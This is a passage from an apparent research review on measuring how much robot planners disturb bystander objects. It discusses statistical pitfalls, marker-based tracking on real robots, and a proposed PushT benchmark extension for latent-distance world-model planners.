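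These calculations assume that the trials are independent. A thousand episodes in five kitchens provide less information than a thousand independent trials would, since a badly placed toaster affects every episode in its kitchen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* addresses a similar problem by resampling its 47 task templates to calculate uncertainty, so that several versions of one template don't count as separate evidence.

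Results also vary between training runs. The agents that Ni and colleagues penalized from the start had an average success rate of 18.0% over five runs, but the middle three runs averaged 4.8%. A single run could have made the method look fairly good or useless. For a goal-image planner, training the world model several times and testing each version would help guard against this problem.

Averages can also mislead when a few objects travel a long way. In *HumanCLAW*, the objects that Gemma-4-31B disturbed moved 1.86 m on average over the full benchmark, but 9.38 m in a test of 100 episodes. A few extreme displacements probably account for the second figure, so it is a poor measure of an ordinary episode. The median and the worst case would be more informative.

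### What real robots can measure

A real kitchen has no record of every object's position, but an examiner can track a few objects well. *SPICE* (2026) tested a robot that reaches past branches, sometimes by pressing them down. A camera tracked the branch using an ArUco marker, a printed square pattern whose position software can calculate from an image. The researchers recorded the branch's largest drop below its height at first contact, which is the kind of peak measure plan B calls for. They also recorded the highest reading from the robot's touch sensors during contact.

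Markers show rotation as well as position. *Affordance-Guided Dual-Armed Disassembly Teleoperation for Mating Parts* (2025) adds changes in the two as $\lVert \Delta p_t \rVert + \theta_t$, where $\Delta p_t$ is the change in an object's position and $\theta_t$ is the angle through which it has turned. The sum depends on the units. If a glass moves 10 cm and tips through 90 degrees (1.57 radians), the tipping dominates when distance is in metres (0.10 + 1.57) but hardly counts when it is in millimetres (100 + 1.57). Reporting the two separately is safer, because for a full glass the angle matters more than the distance.

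The arm tends to hide markers just when it is close enough to do damage, so a missing reading should be recorded as missing, not as zero movement. A visible marker also changes the input to the planner's encoder, and a glass with a bold pattern may be easier to avoid than a plain one. Putting the markers on the side facing away from the planner's camera would help with this.

An examiner can check much of the rest by simple inspection, such as weighing the glass before and after each trial, counting the plates, putting hidden tags on objects that have lookalikes, and looking at the floor. The examiner should not know which planner ran the trial. The time the examiner needs to restore the scene is also a useful measure, since it reflects how much trouble the robot would cause its owner.

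Even a careful test will miss some harms. Detecting contamination requires a laboratory swab or a harmless dye, hairline cracks may be visible only under a magnifier, and a jar with a broken seal may look normal for days. Plastic tumblers can replace crystal in most trials, but the examiner has to decide beforehand which falls would have broken a real glass, such as any fall from the table to a hard floor.

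### Measurements of latent-distance planners

None of the policies that Mai and colleagues compared chooses actions by searching for the smallest latent distance. Despite its name, VLA-JEPA predicts the future only during training. Mai and colleagues explicitly distinguish such policies from latent world-model planners.

One search for a disturbance score on a latent-distance planner found no study that tracked everything else in the scene, which is weak evidence that none exists. The nearest measurement is the count of block contacts in Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment. It covers one object that the researchers named in advance, and doesn't show how far the block moved.

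In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took world models trained on the block-pushing task PushT and tested planning with them on Avoid-T, where the agent has to move about without running into the block. Planning went badly, even though the two tasks have the same physics and similar-looking scenes.

The reason is that in the training data, which are recordings of people or programs pushing a block, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A world model can therefore match the recordings well by predicting that the agent will approach the block, whatever action the model is given. When the researchers changed the actions in these situations, the model's predictions changed less than they should have. Models given true positions instead of images also got worse when the goal changed, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

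A world model with this flaw predicts much the same result for a careful detour and a shove, so it can't compare them. Robot recordings may produce the same flaw, because people steering the arm usually move it towards the object they want to pick up. Nam and colleagues measured prediction errors and planning success, but their benchmark doesn't report how far a planner displaces bystanders.

Adding that measurement to an existing benchmark would take fairly little work. PushT already runs in a simulator that records positions, so a researcher could place a second block near the pusher's route, include it in the goal image and log how far it moves. Only some versions should leave room for a detour. A block can't spill, so the test would also need an object whose condition can be damaged, such as a tray of loose beads.

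The log should include the disturbance that the world model predicted for the chosen plan, alongside what happened. If the world model predicted that the second block would move and the planner chose the plan anyway, the cost function needs to change. If the world model predicted that the block would stay still but it moved, the model needs better training data.
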